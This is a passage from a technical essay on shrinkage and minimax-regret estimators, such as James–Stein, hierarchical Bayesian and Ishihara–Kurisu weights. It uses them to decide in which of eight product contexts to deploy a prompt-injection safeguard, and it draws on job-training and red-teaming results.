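$$w_{JS} = 1 - \frac{(K-3)\,\sigma^2}{S}, \qquad S = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(\hat\theta_k-\bar{\hat\theta}\right)^2 .$$

It needs at least four contexts. The formula is easier to understand by first supposing that the developer fixes a weight w before seeing the data. Let $\bar\theta$ be the average of the true benefits and D the sum of squared distances from it, $\sum_k(\theta_k-\bar\theta)^2$. The expected total squared error is then

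$$\sigma^2 + w^2 (K-1)\sigma^2 + (1-w)^2 D .$$

The first term is the error in the average, which does not depend on w. The second is the noise left in the differences between contexts, and the third is the error from shrinking real differences. With no shrinkage, w = 1 and the total is Kσ². A small reduction in w from 1 lowers the second term roughly in proportion to the reduction, but raises the third only in proportion to its square. A little shrinkage therefore always helps, even if the contexts differ a great deal.

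The best fixed weight is D/(D + (K − 1)σ²). The developer doesn't know D but does observe S, whose expected value is D + (K − 1)σ². Replacing D with S − (K − 1)σ² gives a weight of 1 − (K − 1)σ²/S, which is almost exactly the James–Stein weight. The James–Stein weight uses K − 3 instead of K − 1 because the average of 1/S is larger than 1 divided by the average of S.

In the example, σ² is 66.1 and the estimates lie 4, 4, 10, 2, −8, −4, −10 and 2 points from their average. Squaring and adding these gives S = 320. The weight is

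$$w_{JS} = 1 - \frac{5 \times 66.1}{320} \approx -0.03 .$$

A negative weight would move each estimate to the opposite side of the average from its test result, so the contexts with the worst results would get the highest estimates. The standard correction replaces any negative weight with 0, which also lowers the expected error. With this correction, the James–Stein estimate is +6 in every context, so a developer who decides by its sign deploys everywhere.

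The weight is 0 because the eight estimates are closer together than chance alone would usually leave them. If all the true benefits were equal, S would average 463 and would be 320 or more in 68% of rounds. But the benefits may still differ. If they varied between contexts with a standard deviation of 5 points, S would be 320 or less in about one round in six. Just one more successful attack in translation with the safeguard on would have raised the weight to about 0.09.

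James and Stein's guarantee applies to the total error across contexts, not to the error in each one. Suppose the safeguard really gains 8 points in seven contexts and loses 8 in translation. The best fixed weight is then about 0.33. At that weight, the expected total squared error falls from 529 to 217, and in each of the seven contexts it falls from 66 to 16. In translation it rises from 66 to 103, because shrinking makes the estimate about 9 points too high on average. The developer would wrongly add the safeguard there in 65% of rounds, compared with 16% under the separate rule.

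Whether that trade is acceptable depends on whom the errors affect. A developer who cares about average performance across its products may accept it, but people who use only the translation tool get nothing from better estimates for the browser agent.

### Unequal standard errors

A single weight makes less sense when some contexts have many more trials than others, because more precise estimates should be shrunk less. In *SURE Estimates for a Heteroscedastic Hierarchical Model*, Xie, Kou and Brown (2012) point out that statisticians knew much less about which shrinkage estimators work well in this case than when all estimates are equally precise, although unequal precision is more common in practice.

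A natural choice is to give context k the weight

$$w_k = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\sigma_k^2} ,$$

where λ is the variance of the true benefits between contexts. Suppose this variance is 36, for a standard deviation of 6 points. A context with 50 attacks on each side then gets a weight of 0.35, and one with 200 attacks on each side gets 0.69.

The difficulty is choosing λ. The usual method is maximum likelihood, which picks the value that makes the data most probable if the true benefits follow a normal distribution. Xie and colleagues instead estimate the squared error that each choice would produce and pick the choice with the lowest estimate. For weights $w_k$ and a common target m, as *Estimating the Mean and Variance of a High-dimensional Normal Distribution* (2018) sets out the formula, the estimated error is

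$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[(1-w_k)^2(\hat\theta_k-m)^2+(2w_k-1)\,\sigma_k^2\right] .$$

If $w_k$ is 1, context k contributes $\sigma_k^2$, the error of its own estimate. If $w_k$ is 0, it contributes the squared gap between estimate and target, minus $\sigma_k^2$, because noise adds that much to the squared gap on average. The developer can calculate all of this without knowing the true benefits.

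This approach depends less on the assumed model than maximum likelihood does. Xie and colleagues also offer a version that drops the formula for $w_k$, and they report that their estimators' good properties do not depend heavily on normality. But those properties are asymptotic, meaning they hold as the number of contexts grows large, and the example has only eight. Using each context's own standard error in the example still gives full pooling, because the estimated error is lowest at λ = 0.

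All these methods can do badly if the contexts form distinct clusters. If a safeguard gains 15 points in every agent and loses 3 in every chat tool, the average describes neither group. *Estimating the Mean and Variance of a High-dimensional Normal Distribution* proposes shrinking each estimate toward the cluster it most likely belongs to. With eight contexts, a developer would have trouble finding clusters from the estimates alone, so it would be better to define them in advance based on how the products work.

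### Hierarchical Bayesian models

The same weights follow from a model with two levels. At the lower level, each estimate varies around its context's true benefit with standard error $\sigma_k$. At the upper level, the true benefits vary around a common mean m with standard deviation τ. For given m and τ, the updated mean for context k is $w_k\,\hat\theta_k+(1-w_k)\,m$, where $w_k$ is the weight for unequal standard errors with λ = τ². The optimistic and pessimistic engineers did the same calculation for one context and had to supply m and τ themselves, but here the eight contexts together provide evidence about both. *PEBS* (2026) uses this weight for the human raters whose judgments train a reward model (a model that scores another model's answers). It combines an estimate from each rater's own data with one from all raters' data. In an example with 31 hospitals, *Shrinkage Estimation in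 Multilevel Normal Models* (2012) finds that typical estimates should move about 70% of the way toward the common target, which is expected to work better than either no shrinkage or full shrinkage.

A fully Bayesian analysis also puts priors on m and τ and averages over the values that remain plausible. In the safeguard example, flat priors on both give an average weight of about 0.23. The estimates become +3.7 for translation, +4.1 for summaries and +8.3 for the browser agent. The developer deploys everywhere, as with James–Stein, but the analysis still allows for some difference between contexts instead of setting it to zero.

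Researchers who evaluate language models have started to use these statistical models because their data are often sparse. In the multilingual benchmarks that *DEPART* (2026) analyses, for instance, many combinations of language and benchmark have a single trial. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) present *HiBayES*, a general framework with software from the UK AI Security Institute, which they recommend for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points each.

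Most of the paper's own demonstrations use far more data. In one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding and 6,768 reasoning questions, and the hierarchical model estimated its accuracy at 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning, close to the raw averages. Another compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on four benchmarks of 257 to 3,498 questions. The hierarchical model and ordinary t-tests found differences on the same two benchmarks. With samples that large, each benchmark's own data outweigh the data from the others, so pooling changes the estimates little.

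The prior matters much more in small samples. Luettgau and colleagues give the spread between domains a prior with a scale of 0.1 in log-odds, which is about 2 percentage points at an attack success rate of 30%. Thousands of answers easily override this prior. But if the spread were 0.1, the estimate for a context with 50 attacks would put a weight of only about 0.1 on that context's own success rate. A developer who copied this default into a small red-team exercise would come close to assuming the pooled rule.

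Their third demonstration is closer to the developer's situation. Four models attempted 165 agent tasks, mostly ten times each at a given level of reasoning effort. More reasoning helped o3-mini at every difficulty and o1 on all but the hard tasks. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, a 2026 conference abstract, compares four methods on question-answering and agent benchmarks. When the amount of agent data changed, the hierarchical model's estimates of the effect of reasoning moved a quarter as much as those from the cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups of results. This stability is limited evidence in the hierarchical model's favor, because heavy shrinkage makes even a wrong estimate stable.

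*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory trial in which 153 novices had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that model steps in producing a virus. About half could use language models, and the rest had only the internet. No single task showed a significant difference in the main analysis. A hierarchical model that pooled across the tasks estimated that access to language models multiplies success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The pooled estimate hardly changed under other statistical models, but the estimates for individual tasks did, and a developer deciding separately for each context depends on estimates of that less stable kind.

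The spread between groups, which determines the shrinkage weight, is hard to estimate. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) divides the variation in benchmark scores among tasks, models and agents (the software that lets a model use tools). On the GAIA benchmark, agents account for 4% of the variation under an ordinary linear mixed model and 47% under a Bayesian version. Agents are nearly interchangeable at 4% but need separate treatment at 47%.

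Hierarchical models also gain precision by assuming more. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, describes fitting related statistical models to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. The statistical models gave narrower intervals than simple averages, with similar estimates of accuracy, provided that their assumptions suited the data. The developer mainly assumes that the contexts are similar enough to be worth combining. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues assume this only for some contexts, pooling Python with C++ but treating coding and law as independent. They also use a set of priors, which produces a range of answers. If translation gets the safeguard under every prior in the set, the decision doesn't depend on which of them is chosen.

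Some Bayesian methods don't pool. In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) put a separate prior on each question and prove that, with a uniform prior, their method ranks models in the same order as plain averages. For the safeguard, the equivalent is adding one success and one failure to each set of 50 attacks. This multiplies every estimated cut in attack success by 50/52, so translation's falls from 6 points to 5.8 and spreadsheets' from 12 to 11.5. No estimate crosses the 10-point threshold, so the decisions match those of the separate rule.

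Hierarchical models can also help decide how much to test. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) uses one to end an evaluation once the estimate is precise enough, by default when a 97% interval is narrower than 5 percentage points. In nine trial settings with about 200 items and ten runs of each, this cut the planned trials by 57% to 97% and changed the score by 0.6 percentage points on average. The hierarchical model pools items within one combination of AI model and task, so it doesn't use data from other contexts, but the saved trials could be run there. A fixed precision is the wrong target for a yes-or-no decision, because the browser agent, at +16, needs less precision than spreadsheets, at +2.

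### Accurate estimates and good decisions

James–Stein and the methods that followed it are designed to produce estimates close to the truth, but the developer needs estimates on the correct side of zero. If the true benefit is +20 points and the estimate is +1, the decision is right despite a squared error of 361. An estimate of −1 when the true benefit is +2 has a squared error of 9 but leads to the wrong decision.

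Shrinkage can therefore lower squared error and still make decisions worse. Suppose the true net benefit is +6 in four contexts and −6 in four others. The fixed weight that minimizes expected squared error is 0.38, which cuts the total error from 529 to 244. But the share of wrong decisions rises from 23% to 29%, and regret rises from 1.4 points to 1.7.

The true average here is zero, so the average estimate doesn't help predict whether any context's benefit is positive or negative. Multiplying a context's own estimate by 0.38 brings it closer to the truth on average without changing its sign. Adding 0.62 times the average estimate then introduces noise that sometimes changes the sign.

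A less accurate estimate can also lead to better decisions. Suppose one context has a true benefit of +2 and the average over all eight is +12. Pooling makes the estimate for that context about 10 points too high and raises its expected squared error from 66 to 108. But the separate rule would wrongly withhold the safeguard there 40% of the time, while the pooled rule almost never would, because its error pushes the estimate further above zero, which is the correct side.

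The regret formula in Ishihara and Kurisu's paper covers both cases. If context k has a positive true benefit, the probability of wrongly withholding the safeguard is

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{w\,\theta_k+(1-w)\,\bar\theta}{s}\right) ,$$

where s is the standard error of the weighted mix. Lowering w reduces s, which helps as long as the numerator stays positive and doesn't shrink faster than s does. In squared error, a bias of 5 points costs the same in either direction. Here a bias away from zero helps, and a bias toward or past zero hurts.

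Squared error is a better guide when the planner chooses an amount. Opocher describes two 2026 papers on such choices, one by Moon on small adjustments to many policies and one by Yamin on dividing a fixed budget among poor households. In both, shrunken estimates can produce better allocations than raw ones. A household's payment depends on how poor it is, so the size of every estimate matters. The decision to turn a safeguard on or off depends only on the estimate's sign, so Ishihara and Kurisu choose their weights to limit regret instead of squared error.

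## Calculating how far to shrink

Before choosing weights this way, the developer has to set Ishihara and Kurisu's variation limit κ, the furthest that any context's true net benefit can lie from the average. The parameter space is then

$$\Theta(\kappa) = \left\{\theta : |\theta_k-\bar\theta| \le \kappa \ \text{ for every } k\right\}.$$

If κ is 4 points and the true average is +6, every context's benefit lies between +2 and +10. The assumption doesn't restrict the average itself, which could be +6, zero or −20.

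For a given κ, the weights depend only on the standard errors and the number of contexts. A developer with a rough idea of the attack success rates can therefore calculate the weights before running any attacks. The James–Stein weight, by contrast, depends on the test results.

### The regret of a shrunken estimate

The weighted mix $w_k\hat\theta_k + (1-w_k)\bar{\hat\theta}$ is a sum of normal estimates, so it is normal too. Its mean is

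$$w_k\theta_k + (1-w_k)\bar\theta = \theta_k - (1-w_k)(\theta_k-\bar\theta) ,$$

which differs from the true benefit by a share $1-w_k$ of the gap between the context and the average. That difference is the bias.

The variance takes slightly more work, because a context's own estimate enters twice, once directly and once as part of the average. The two parts have a covariance of $\sigma_k^2/K$, which gives

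$$s_k^2(w_k) = \left\{w_k^2 + \frac{2w_k(1-w_k)}{K}\right\}\sigma_k^2 + (1-w_k)^2\,\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\sigma_j^2 .$$

If all the standard errors equal σ, this simplifies to

$$s(w) = \sigma\sqrt{w^2 + \frac{1-w^2}{K}} .$$

In the safeguard example, s is 2.9 points at a weight of 0, 4.8 at one half and 8.1 at 1.

The developer makes the wrong choice in context k when the mix falls on the other side of zero from $\theta_k$. Let $d_k$ be how much further from zero the context's benefit is than the average, measured on the context's own side of zero. For a context at +8 with an average of +5, $d_k$ is 3. For a context at −2 with an average of +6, it is 8. Total regret is

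$$R = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\,|\theta_k|\;\Phi\!\left(-\frac{|\theta_k|-(1-w_k)\,d_k}{s_k(w_k)}\right).$$

When $d_k$ is positive, shrinking biases the estimate in the harmful direction, toward zero or past it. When $d_k$ is negative, shrinking biases the estimate away from zero.

### Replacing the exact maximum with a bound

The ideal method would take each possible set of weights, find the true benefits in Θ(κ) that cause the most regret, and keep the weights for which this maximum is smallest. With eight contexts, that means searching over eight benefits together for every candidate set of eight weights, because each benefit affects the average. If coding's benefit falls, the average falls too, which changes the chance of making the wrong decision about translation. Ishihara and Kurisu consider the exact calculation too demanding when there are many contexts.

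Economists are developing general algorithms for such problems. *On the numerical approximation of minimax regret rules via fictitious play* (2025) treats the problem as a repeated game between the decision maker and an opponent who picks the true values. In fictitious play, each side responds to the other's past choices. *Epsilon-Minimax Solutions of Statistical Decision Problems* (2025) compares this method with another, called hedge, on a treatment-choice problem reduced to a finite list of rules. Hedge took 2 rounds to certify a rule as within a set tolerance of the best possible, and fictitious play took 14. A developer with few contexts could try these methods, but would no longer have a short formula for the weights.

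Ishihara and Kurisu take a shortcut. Under the variation limit $d_k$ can never exceed κ, so they replace every $d_k$ with κ. This can only raise the regret formula, and it removes the average, so that each term now depends on a single true benefit. They can then find the worst value for each context separately:

$$\max_{\theta\in\Theta(\kappa)} R \;\le\; \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\, s_k(w_k)\;\eta\!\left(\frac{(1-w_k)\,\kappa}{s_k(w_k)}\right), \qquad \eta(a) = \max_{t\ge 0}\, t\,\Phi(a-t) .$$

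The function η is the one that gave the thresholds for a developer who weighs the two kinds of mistake differently.

Each term on the right contains only one weight, so the developer can minimise the terms one at a time. The traffic shares $p_k$ multiply the terms but don't move their minimum, so they drop out of the choice. The whole procedure is:

1. Choose κ and estimate each standard error $\sigma_k$.
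2. For each context, try weights from 0 to 1 and calculate $s_k(w_k)$.
3. Keep the weight with the smallest $\psi_k(w_k) = s_k(w_k)\,\eta\big((1-w_k)\kappa/s_k(w_k)\big)$.
4. Deploy in the context if its weighted mix is zero or more.

A spreadsheet can do all of this, because $t\,\Phi(a-t)$ has a single peak in t and is easy to maximise.

### What η measures

Suppose a developer decides by the sign of an estimate that is biased toward the wrong side of zero by *a* times its standard error. Then η(*a*) is the most regret this rule can cause, measured in standard errors.

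| Bias toward the wrong side (standard errors) | Worst true benefit (standard errors) | η, the maximum regret (standard errors) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 1.13 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 1.67 | 1.05 |

The first row is the familiar single-context case. With more bias, the developer can make the wrong decision even where the true benefit is large, so the values in both columns rise. When the bias is very large, the maximum regret is close to the bias.

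For a single decision, this expression is the exact maximum regret. In *Evidence Aggregation for Treatment Choice*, Ishihara and Kitagawa (2026) study a planner deciding on a policy for one population using trials from others. They prove that the maximum regret of a weighted average of the trials is s·η(b/s), where s is the average's standard deviation and b is its largest possible bias. Their proof requires the set of possible effects to be symmetric around zero and unchanged when the same number is added to every effect, and Θ(κ) meets both conditions. For one context, the largest bias is (1 − w)κ.

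So the bound for eight contexts is the sum of eight exact worst cases. It is too high only because these cannot all happen together, since eight contexts cannot all be κ above their own average.

Ishihara and Kitagawa also give some reason to consider only weighted averages. They limit how much any two populations can differ, and show that no other kind of rule has a smaller maximum regret if the largest possible bias of the nearest trial is less than about 1.25 times its standard error. A context's own trials meet this condition if the tests match deployment, because they then have no bias.

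### Balancing bias against noise

A lower weight makes the estimate less noisy but more biased. To find the best balance with equal standard errors, write $a = (1-w)\kappa/s(w)$ for the bias in standard errors, and t*(a) for the worst true benefit in the table above. The slope of η is Φ(a − t*(a)), which is the chance of a wrong decision in that worst case. Differentiating ψ then gives

$$\psi'(w) = \Phi\big(a-t^*(a)\big)\,\Big\{s'(w)\,\big[t^*(a)-a\big]-\kappa\Big\} .$$

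Inside the braces, the first term is the harm from the extra noise that comes with a higher weight, and κ is the benefit from less bias. The best weight makes them equal, unless one is larger over the whole range of weights.

At w = 0 the slope s′(0) is zero, so only the saving remains. If κ is above zero, moving slightly away from the pooled rule therefore always lowers the bound. As κ approaches zero, so does the best weight, and the developer ends up close to the pooled rule.

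At w = 1 there is no bias, t*(0) is 0.752 and s′(1) is (1 − 1/K)σ. The two terms are then equal when

$$\kappa = 0.752\left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right)\sigma .$$

Ishihara and Kurisu show that their rule differs from the separate rule below this value. At or above it, the two rules are identical because the bound falls all the way to w = 1. It does so because s′(w) and t*(a) − a are both smaller at lower weights. For the eight contexts, the threshold is 5.3 points, so a developer who thinks a context could differ from the average by 6 points should not shrink at all.

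Maximum regret rises in proportion to the bias, even when the bias is small, by about 0.23 points for each point of bias. A little shrinkage therefore adds some regret through bias, and if κ is large enough, it adds more than it removes by reducing noise. Under squared error, by contrast, a little shrinkage always helps.

Minimising the worst-case squared error in each context would give weights of 0.06, 0.22 and 0.38 for κ of 2, 4 and 6 points, while minimising the regret bound gives much larger weights of 0.26, 0.68 and 1. Ishihara and Kitagawa find the same pattern in data from 14 job-training trials. When the decision is about a programme for Japanese women aged 25 and over, their regret method gives the most similar trial a weight of more than 0.6, compared with about 0.3 under the squared-error method. In their simulations, maximum regret was up to about 40% higher with the squared-error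 weights.

For a given number of contexts, the weight depends only on the ratio of κ to σ. Running four times as many attacks halves σ, which has the same effect on the weight as doubling κ. With 200 attacks on each side instead of 50, the developer would stop shrinking at a κ of 2.7 points.

Splitting contexts more finely without running more attacks lowers the weight at a given κ. If the developer split each of the eight contexts in two, the standard error would rise to 11.5 points, and at κ = 4 the weight would fall from 0.68 to 0.38. The smaller contexts might also differ more from one another, which would be a reason to raise κ and therefore the weight.

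### How close the bound is

Minimising an upper bound is useful only if it gives nearly the same weight as minimising the true maximum. Ishihara and Kurisu compare the two weights in their April 2025 draft but not in their June 2024 draft. The *Journal of Econometrics* published the paper in November 2025, according to Tohoku University's *Details of the Researcher*.

With equal standard errors, equal traffic and an even number of contexts, the bound is provably at most twice the true maximum regret. Suppose half the contexts are κ above the average and half are κ below it. For a suitable average, every context in the upper half is at its own worst case, so the upper half alone accounts for half the bound. The lower half can only add to this. With an odd number of contexts, one is left over, so the guarantee is slightly weaker. For seven contexts, the factor is 7/3.

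Their numerical results are much better than the guarantee. The table gives the smallest maximum regret achievable with a common weight and the smallest value of the bound, both in standard errors.

| κ (standard errors) | True maximum, 4 contexts | Bound, 4 contexts | True maximum, 20 contexts | Bound, 20 contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.085 | 0.085 | 0.038 | 0.038 |
| 0.25 | 0.107 | 0.141 | 0.101 | 0.110 |
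| 0.5 | 0.157 | 0.169 | 0.155 | 0.159 |
| 0.75 | 0.170 | 0.170 | 0.170 | 0.170 |

With 20 contexts and κ at a quarter of a standard error, the rule's true maximum regret can't exceed 0.110. The best common weight has a maximum regret of 0.101, so using the bound raises maximum regret by at most 9%. With four contexts, the increase could be up to 32%. These percentages are probably too high, because Ishihara and Kurisu estimated the true maximum by trying many random sets of benefits, which can miss the worst one.

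For 20 contexts, the bound was at most 1.4 times the true maximum at every weight in the four settings. Equal traffic across contexts is also an unfavourable case for the method. If one context had nearly all the traffic, only its worst case would matter much, and the bound would be almost exact.

Suppose κ is 2 points for the eight safeguard contexts, and the true benefit is +2 in four of them and −2 in the other four. At a weight of 0.26, the developer chooses wrongly 44% of the time and loses 0.88 points on average. The upper bound is 1.00, so the true maximum average loss is between 0.88 and 1.00 points. The same calculation with κ = 4 gives a range of 1.29 to 1.32.

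### Weights for the eight contexts

The calculation for κ = 4 looks like this, with everything except the weight, the ratio and η in percentage points.

| Weight | Largest bias | Standard deviation of the mix | Bias ÷ standard deviation | η | Bound on regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 2.9 | 1.39 | 0.70 | 2.01 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 4.8 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 1.35 |
| 0.68 | 1.3 | 5.9 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 1.32 |
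| 0.85 | 0.6 | 7.1 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 1.34 |
| 1 | 0 | 8.1 | 0 | 0.17 | 1.38 |

The bound is lowest at a weight of 0.68. The same calculation gives a weight of 0.26 and a bound of 1.00 for κ = 2, and a weight of 1 and a bound of 1.38 for κ = 6. Applying these weights to the test results gives the following shrunken estimates.

| Context | κ = 2 (weight 0.26) | κ = 4 (weight 0.68) | κ = 6 (weight 1) |
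|---|---|---|---|
| Support chat | +7.0 | +8.7 | +10 |
| Coding | +7.0 | +8.7 | +10 |
| Browser agent | +8.6 | +12.8 | +16 |
| Email agent | +6.5 | +7.4 | +8 |
| Document summaries | +3.9 | +0.6 | −2 |
| Spreadsheets | +5.0 | +3.3 | +2 |
| Translation | +3.4 | −0.8 | −4 |
| Medical information | +6.5 | +7.4 | +8 |

The developer adds the safeguard to all eight contexts if κ is 2, to all but translation if κ is 4, and to all but translation and summaries if κ is 6. The cutoff is about 3.7 points for translation and about 4.3 for summaries, so a modest disagreement about κ can change both decisions.

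The decision on translation at κ = 4 is also less well supported than it looks. A weight just under 0.6 would have kept the safeguard there, but using that weight in every context would raise the bound by less than 0.01 points.

The test results also support using the safeguard in translation. If no context can differ from the average by more than 4 points, the true benefits that best fit the data average +6, with translation at +2. The rule still withholds the safeguard because it also guards against cases such as a true benefit of +4 in four contexts and −4 in the other four. The true average would then be zero, and tests would produce an average estimate of +6 or more less than 2% of the time.

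Lim and Park raised this problem with judging a rule over repeated tests. A developer who firmly believed in a κ of 4 would have good reason to override the rule and add the safeguard to translation. To leave it out, the developer would need to believe that translation could be further from the average than a κ of 4 allows.

### Unequal numbers of trials

Developers rarely test every context equally. When the standard errors differ, each context gets its own weight and its own threshold, 0.752(1 − 1/K)σₖ, for ignoring the average. The table shows the weight for one context when the other seven have 50 attacks on each side, assuming the same attack success rates throughout.

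| Attacks on each side in this context | Standard error (points) | Weight at κ = 0 | Weight at κ = 2 | Weight at κ = 4 | κ at which the weight reaches 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12.9 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 8.5 |
| 50 | 8.1 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.68 | 5.3 |
| 500 | 2.6 | 0.53 | 1 | 1 | 1.7 |

The estimate for a context with only 20 attacks on each side depends mostly on data from the other contexts even at κ = 4, while the estimate for one with 500 can be calculated without that data once κ reaches 1.7 points. Ishihara and Kurisu see the same pattern in the job-training data, which they divide into 24 groups of people. With κ set at $1,000, groups with a standard error below about $1,300 get a weight of 1.

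At κ = 0, all the contexts have exactly the same benefit, but the well-tested context's own estimate still gets a weight of 0.53. This is because the average weights all eight estimates equally, however many attacks are behind each one. Its standard error is 2.7 points, compared with 2.6 for the well-tested context's own estimate.

With no bias to worry about, the developer just minimises the variance. Let V be the variance of the average. The best weight is

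$$w_k = \frac{V-\sigma_k^2/K}{\sigma_k^2+V-2\sigma_k^2/K} = \frac{9}{17} \approx 0.53 .$$

The context's own estimate also makes up one eighth of the average, so its total share is 9/17 + (1/8)(8/17) = 10/17. The developer ran 850 attacks on each side, and 500 of them, or 10/17, were in this context. The rule therefore gives every attack equal weight for this context, which is the best use of the data if all the benefits are the same. The resulting standard error is 2.0 points.

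The other seven contexts don't get this advantage. Their weight at κ = 0 is zero, so their decisions depend on the plain average, which has a standard error of 2.7 points. The developer could add the safeguard in seven contexts and leave it out of the eighth while assuming that all eight benefit equally. Shrinking toward an average that gives more weight to better-tested contexts would avoid this.

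## Choosing the limit on differences between contexts

The rule drops the safeguard for translation when κ exceeds about 3.7 points, and for document summaries when it exceeds about 4.3. The developer has to choose κ before applying the rule. Estimating it from the 800 attacks isn't safe, because eight noisy estimates look much the same whether the true benefits are identical or several points apart.

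### Why the trials cannot set κ

As we saw from the James–Stein weight, the eight estimates are closer together than noise alone would usually make them. S, the sum of their squared distances from the average, is 4.8 times σ². If the true benefits were equal, this ratio would follow a chi-square distribution with 7 degrees of freedom, which has a mean of 7. Subtracting the expected noise gives a negative number, so the estimated spread is set to zero, which leads to the pooled rule.

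But a ratio this low is also unsurprising when the contexts differ. The table shows the case in which half the contexts lie κ above the average and half lie κ below it.

| True κ (points) | Average ratio of S to σ² | Rounds with a ratio of 4.8 or less |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0 | 32% |
| 2 | 7.5 | 28% |
| 4 | 8.9 | 19% |
| 6 | 11.4 | 10% |
| 8 | 14.7 | 3% |

In this arrangement, the data are evidence against a κ of 8, but they don't distinguish 2 from 6, and both decisions change between those values. The data are even less informative about any single context. Translation's estimate is 10 points below the average, and the standard error of that difference is 7.6 points, so the 95% interval runs from 25 points below the average to 5 above it.

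A developer who estimated κ anyway would often pool by mistake. If every context were actually 4 points from the average, the estimated spread would still be zero in 39% of rounds.

Armstrong and Kolesár (2015), in *Optimal inference in a class of regression models*, prove a general version of this for confidence intervals. Suppose an unknown function's steepness has a limit C, and an analyst estimates C from the data in order to report a shorter interval when the function looks flat. The resulting intervals must either be barely shorter than those built for the largest C allowed, or cover the truth less often than stated. In one standard case, when the function is perfectly flat, the interval built for the largest C allowed is already 95.2% as efficient as one designed only for flat functions, so an analyst who maintains the stated coverage can gain less than 5% by estimating C.

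The proof needs the set of allowed functions to be convex and symmetric (if a function is allowed, so is its negative), and Θ(κ) is both. The theorem covers intervals, not yes-or-no decisions, but Ishihara and Kurisu cite this line of work as the reason the analyst must supply κ, and the figures above show the same difficulty.

Armstrong and Kolesár also describe ways around the result. One is to add an assumption that breaks the symmetry. For example, a developer might be sure that the safeguard never makes attacks easier, so no net benefit can be below −10 points. Another is to accept a weaker guarantee, such as intervals that are right on average instead of in every case. That may be enough for a developer who only cares about the total over all eight contexts, but it gives no assurance about translation.

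A more recent proposal does not require the analyst to know the limit. Armstrong, Kline and Sun (2023), in *Adapting to Misspecification*, consider an analyst with one estimate that is unbiased but noisy and another that is precise but may be biased. If the analyst assumes a limit on the bias that is too low, squared error grows without bound as the true bias increases. They instead compare each method's squared error with that of an imaginary analyst who knows the size of the bias, and choose the method that keeps the largest ratio between the two as small as possible.

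They apply it to a study of how newspapers affect turnout in American elections. Their best method's squared error is at most 44% above the informed analyst's. Using an ordinary 5% test to choose between the two estimates can produce a squared error 118% above the informed analyst's.

A simpler version does nearly as well, at 46%. It moves the noisy estimate toward the precise one by λ standard errors of the difference between them, or all the way if they are closer than that. In the newspaper study λ is 0.64, and it is higher when the precise estimate has a larger advantage in precision. Here the overall average has one eighth of the variance of translation's own estimate, which is a larger advantage than in the newspaper study, so λ would be above 0.64. Even 0.64 would shift translation's estimate by 0.64 × 7.6 points, from −4 to about +0.9, so the developer would add the safeguard.

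This is useful as a second opinion, but it is designed to estimate one number with small squared error. Methods designed for squared error shrink more than those designed for regret.

### What κ did in the job-training data

Ishihara and Kurisu had to choose κ themselves when they applied their rule to the National Job Training Partnership Act Study, a randomised trial of a training programme in the United States. The study recorded applicants' earnings for 30 months after assigning them to training or no training. Ishihara and Kurisu divided the applicants into 24 groups by race (Black, Hispanic or other), sex, marital status, and whether they had worked at least 12 weeks in the previous year. They then subtracted the training's cost of $774 from each group's estimated gain in earnings.

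The estimates differ a good deal between groups, but none is statistically significant. Their average is about +$541.

| Rule | Who gets the training |
|---|---|
| Pooled rule | All 24 groups |
| James–Stein-type rule for unequal standard errors | All 24 groups, because its weights are close to zero |
| Shrinkage rule, κ = $500 | Every group with a positive estimate and some with a negative one |
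| Shrinkage rule, κ = $1,000 | The same groups as under the separate rule |
| Separate rule | Only groups with a positive estimate |

At κ = $1,000 the rule still shrinks the noisiest groups' estimates, but not by enough to change any decision. Shrinkage therefore changes decisions in these data only if κ is well below $1,000.

Ishihara and Kurisu argue that $500 is realistic by comparing the estimates with what noise alone would produce. If the training were worth the same to every group, the gap between the highest and lowest of the 24 estimates would have a median of about $10,000. The actual gap is $7,489. They conclude that even the smallest values of κ are consistent with the data.

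That conclusion is right, but the check can only rule out small values of κ, and only when the gap is very wide. A narrow gap is consistent with large values too, so it gives no reason to prefer $500 to $1,000. The safeguard example has the same problem, because its estimates span 20 points, from −4 to +16, and noise alone would give a span of about 23 on average.

Ishihara and Kurisu also compare their shrinkage rule with one that restricts the decisions instead of the benefits. The restricted rule may not treat people differently by race, and if it trains men with certain characteristics, it must also train women with the same ones. It trains everyone except unmarried people who had worked more than 12 weeks, whereas the shrinkage rule at κ = $500 trains the Black and Hispanic people in that group. A developer could impose similar restrictions, such as requiring the same safeguards in every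 language, and fewer of its decisions would then depend on κ.

### How much published results vary by context

Evidence about κ has to come from outside the trials that the rule will use, for example from public red-teaming competitions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Attackers succeeded in 4.82% of attempts against agents that call software tools, 3.13% in computer use and 2.51% in coding.

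Those three figures are close together partly because each combines many models. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 16.2% of the time in computer use and 8.9% with tools. For Claude Opus 4.5 the rates were 1.1% and 0.6%. A κ taken from the combined figures would be much too small for Gemini. Participants could also choose which models and scenarios to attack, so some of the variation reflects which ones they focused on.

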